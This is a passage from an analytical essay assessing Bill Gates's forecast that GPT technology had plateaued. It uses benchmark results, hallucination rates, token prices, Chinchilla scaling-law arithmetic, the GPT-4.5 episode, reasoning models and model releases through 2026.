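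OpenAI had indeed disclosed very little, but one of its results counts against this guess. It reported that GPT-5 thinking outperformed o3 while producing 50 to 80% less text, including the reasoning. A developer pushing an old model harder would expect it to produce more text. A router is also a sensible way to save money whether or not models are still improving. Rovatsos offered the idea as a possibility, and he was mainly discussing whether GPT-5 was a step towards general intelligence. GPT-5 could fall well short of that and still be much better than GPT-4.

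### Was it more accurate?

Gates also predicted that AI would become more accurate and much cheaper in two to five years, or between October 2025 and October 2028. GPT-5 came out two months before that period began.

GPT-4 got 64% of the exam questions in GPQA Diamond wrong, while GPT-5 got 14% wrong. Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are harder to compare because OpenAI published no rate for the original GPT-4 on the tests it used in 2025. With web search on and prompts typical of ChatGPT's users, OpenAI found that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When GPT-5 used reasoning, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one.

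The second figure makes GPT-5 look better than it was, because o3 made things up unusually often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives results for three sets of open-ended factual questions, which the models answered without web access and another model then checked online. On the hardest set, 23.5% of o3's claims were false, against 2.8% of GPT-5's. But GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, had a rate of 6.7% on that set, and it did slightly better than GPT-5 on the two easier ones (0.7% against 1.0%, and 1.1% against 1.2%). Much of the improvement over o3 therefore reversed an increase in false claims that had come with reasoning models.

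OpenAI also tested the models on questions about images with the images removed. The older o3 confidently described the missing image 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Such errors matter for the medical uses Gates had in mind.

Independent tests from 2026 found that newer models hallucinated less, but that rates were still high in difficult conversations. *HalluHard* (2026), which uses long conversations chosen to be difficult, reports an average hallucination rate of 64.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 83.8% on questions about medical guidelines. For the later GPT-5.2, with reasoning and web search, the rates were 38.2% and 48.8%. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which includes questions about simulated computer sessions, the rate was 38.4% for GPT-4o and 5.9% for the later GPT-5.5, although the researchers let the newer model write up to 64 times as much before answering. Gates was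 right that accuracy would improve. He also expected it to become good enough for new and reliable applications, but these results do not yet support that for medical advice.

### Was it cheaper?

OpenAI charges software developers by the token, with separate rates for the text they send and the text they get back. At launch, the standard version of GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10.

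A query with 1,000 input tokens (roughly a page and a half of text) and a 500-token answer (roughly three or four paragraphs) cost 6 cents on GPT-4, with 3 cents for the input and 3 cents for the output. On GPT-5, the same query cost about 0.6 cents, or 90% less, with 0.125 cents for the input and 0.5 cents for the output.

But a reasoning model also writes tokens that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills them as output. If GPT-5 reasons for 2,000 tokens before giving the same answer, this adds 2 cents, for a total of about 2.6 cents, which is still 56% less than GPT-4. The saving disappears at about 5,400 hidden tokens. A hard problem can easily exceed that, so it could cost more to solve with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. In that case, the buyer was usually paying for an answer that GPT-4 could not have given. Reasoning also takes time. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists a wait of 72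 seconds before the first word of the answer.

List prices show what customers pay, not what a query costs OpenAI, which was still losing money and had competitors to undercut. Price is still the right measure for Gates's purposes, because he was interested in what clinics and software developers in poor countries could afford. In 2023 ChatGPT users needed a paid subscription to use GPT-4, but OpenAI gave free users limited access to GPT-5. For ordinary queries, his forecast of much cheaper AI had come true before the two years were up.

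## Had scaling stopped paying?

OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a far bigger model on far more text than before. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, but OpenAI did not make it that way. Whether AI capabilities plateaued is therefore a separate question from whether the gains from scaling up pretraining did. The evidence against a capability plateau is now overwhelming. There is a reasonable case that pretraining gains plateaued between about 2023 and 2025, although this may have been only a pause.

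### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their errors:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error at predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is the lowest error any model could reach, because most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by the limited amount of text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero.

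Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute must split it between a bigger model and more text. With these constants, the best split uses about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. Both penalties then fall to about 70% of their previous size (2.8^0.34 and 3.5^0.28 are each about 1.42, and 1/1.42 is about 0.70). Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error above the floor by about 30%.

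The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and found that the formula fitted them badly. This was partly because the constants had been rounded and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, so ten times the compute cuts the error above the floor by about 34%. The practical advice, to increase model size and text in roughly equal proportion, still held after this correction and in a later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

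Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test its advice, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it an error of 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor. Ten times the compute would reduce that gap to 0.104, a hundred times to 0.069 and a thousand times to 0.046. The gains shrink from 0.053 to 0.035 to 0.023, though each requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, so running into them does not show that it broke down.

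The law also gives no way to convert error into useful ability. The first tenfold increase lowers Chinchilla's total error by less than 3%. That small improvement could be concentrated in the few tokens that matter most, such as the deciding step of a proof, or spread over details that no user would notice.

The formula also assumes a supply of fresh text. Hoffmann's team trained its models on most of the text only about once, and it recommended using about ten times as much text for a hundred times the compute. By one of its estimates, a model with a trillion parameters would need 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion. Pretraining could therefore stall because developers ran out of good text, even while the formula still held.

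### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the gains from scaling might be shrinking. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and some employees thought it was not reliably better at programming. One suggested cause was a shortage of good training text. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic.

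The same week, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. This was a significant concession, because Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the earliest believers in scaling. He told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". He had founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, which was looking for a different approach and stood to gain if the old one was exhausted. His claim closely resembles the one Gates made a year earlier, but Sutskever was specifically describing pretraining.

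OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* puts its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's, whereas GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-3. Under the corrected formula, a hundredfold increase cuts the error above the floor by about 56%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 34%. Anyone who expected GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 was expecting more than the scaling law implied. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's prediction error, so outsiders cannot check whether the model improved as much as the law implied.

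GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own tests it scored 71% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 54% for GPT-4o, and 37% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 9%. These are solid gains, but o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests. GPT-4.5 also trailed o3-mini on a standard programming test. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July, less than five months after releasing it.

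This is the best evidence for a pretraining plateau, but it shows only that bigger pretraining had become poor value, not that it had stopped working. The original GPT-4 scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, and two years later a model that answered without extended reasoning scored roughly twice that. Better data and post-training account for some of the improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

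The new models of these years also provide less evidence about scaling than their number suggests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If those models had improved only slightly, it could have been because they had not been scaled up very far. The exceptions do favour the sceptics. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 and did not clearly outperform its best rivals.

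Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, many people would have said in February 2025 that Gates was right, and they would have had a better case than the people who said so that August.

### A second way to spend compute

With reasoning models, developers could also scale the compute used for reinforcement learning and the amount a model writes before it answers. During this training, the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, writing out its working each time. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at breaking problems into steps, noticing mistakes and trying another approach.

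OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved steadily with more compute, both in training and when answering. According to its launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring method to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Returns diminished here too, since the last 19 points took a thousand times as many attempts. But the first 62 points came without a much bigger pretraining run, and in mathematics, where GPT-4 had done very poorly.

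The new method initially required little extra compute. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so they could increase post-training several times over without much affecting the total. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques allowed a developer to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, the pretraining bill falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data, and the saving varies from test to test.

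This is how Epoch AI explains its finding that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more suitable problems than it had, at a time when Anthropic was beating it at coding. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not cutting back on compute overall.

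The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport interpreted the change less favourably. In an August 2025 New Yorker article, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he argued that the industry had turned to post-training because scaling had faltered. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this view, GPT-5 was a heavily tuned old car, and tuning would not take the industry much further.

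Newport was right that companies changed course and that GPT-4.5 disappointed its makers, but their motive for changing is less clear. Reuters reported on OpenAI's reasoning research, then called Q*, in November 2023, and o1 came out before the stories about Orion, so OpenAI had evidently been working on the method well before it could judge GPT-4.5. A company will also move its money to post-training if that improves its models more per dollar, even when pretraining still works as well as it ever did. Newport's car analogy is the weakest part of his argument because it assumes that post-training can only polish abilities a model already has. o1's mathematics results were early evidence that post-training could improve performance more than pretraining a new model would.

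### The record since GPT-5

If Newport's forecast was correct, progress should have slowed once developers used up the easy gains from post-training. METR's time horizons show no such slowdown. GPT-5's horizon was three to four hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The range for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but even its low end is above GPT-5's central estimate.

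Reliability improved less clearly. METR also calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

METR's public record ends in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Epoch AI's capabilities index is more useful for later models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the index put OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 162. GPT-5 has 150, so the best score rose by 16 points in 13 months, compared with 24 to 28 points in the 29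 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By this measure, progress was somewhat faster after GPT-5 than before it.

By November 2026, models were solving problems that had defeated specialists for decades. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 23 November 2026) solved one of the best-known open problems in algorithms. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists wanted a method of finding one that never relies on chance and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method that didn't rely on chance was slower by a factor that grows too slowly to matter much in practice, so the value of the new result is mainly theoretical.

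The three credit its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, an update of OpenAI's September model. They ran the model at its high effort settings, which let it use more compute on a problem, then checked and simplified its output. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as writing that AI had "entirely generated" these ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". He adds that his wife once spent about two years on the problem. The same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP question had been open since the 1970s.

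In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (2026), the optimisation researcher Dmitry Rybin tested the model on more practical problems. He selected ten scheduling-type problems for which nine years of work with commercial software had not found or proved the best solution, and added more from other collections. He reports that one agent, working for about half an hour per problem, outperformed all human-designed software. The model could search the internet, and in a few cases the answer was already in the literature. When he had the model fit a small image-recognition network as an optimisation problem, the network matched the training pictures perfectly but got only about 70% of new ones right, compared with the usual 85%.

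Most of these achievements are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. They are weaker evidence of how much AI has improved at writing or giving advice. But if AI's capabilities had reached a plateau at GPT-4's level, it would not have improved at mathematics either.

### Do bigger pretraining runs pay again?

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the move away from larger training runs would be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, so it would soon cost as much as pretraining and no longer be a cheaper way to improve models. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

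Larger pretraining runs appear to be producing gains again. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that Aidan Clark of OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the company's largest training run. It was the first model that OpenAI pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised AI chips) in its Stargate data centres. The Chinese business outlet Yicai gives the same figure in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). Clark said that, judging by the tests OpenAI runs during pretraining, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was "a larger increase in capabilities than the jump to Sol". This is the most direct evidence of gains from pretraining, because those tests come before most of the post-training. However, OpenAI has not published them, and Clark was speaking at a product launch.

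The published scores are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from Sol's 83%, and 58% on a test of command-line work, up from 37%. It gained only about a point on one software engineering test and less than half a point on a biology test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both models 61 on its general intelligence index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra used fewer tokens to reach that score, but OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token. A buyer who looked only at that index might have drawn the same conclusion as GPT-4.5's critics.

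One way to reduce the influence of reasoning is to make the model answer immediately, without written working (called chain of thought, or CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does this and finds that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Something other than longer written reasoning has therefore improved a great deal.

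Scale alone may not explain the improvement. The newsletter Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning that it runs some of its layers more than once and so does more calculation for each token. OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning. On balance, the evidence suggests that large pretraining runs are worth their cost again, but nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train two otherwise identical models at very different scales and give both the same post-training.

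### What counts as GPT technology?

Gates said that GPT technology had reached a plateau. Whether he was right depends partly on whether that technology includes reasoning models. Technically it does, because they are still transformers that are pretrained on huge amounts of text and produce one token at a time. OpenAI also still sells them under the name GPT. On this reading, o1 showed within a year that Gates was wrong.

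On the narrower reading, the phrase means the 2023 approach, in which developers, as Wildeford put it, "took a model and then made it bigger". Gates may have meant this, since in June 2024 he treated scaling and metacognition as separate dimensions of progress, and reasoning models owe much of their success to something like metacognition. In this sense, his claim holds up fairly well for about two years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* observes that METR's 80% horizons look much like stagnation after GPT-4, followed by rapid improvement once developers scaled reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a bigger model of the old kind, then added little for its price. But if Astra's gains owe much to its pretraining, the plateau was only a pause, even in this narrow sense.

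The narrow reading is not a defense of Gates's forecast about GPT-5, because the forecast was about a particular future product, which OpenAI could build by any method that worked.
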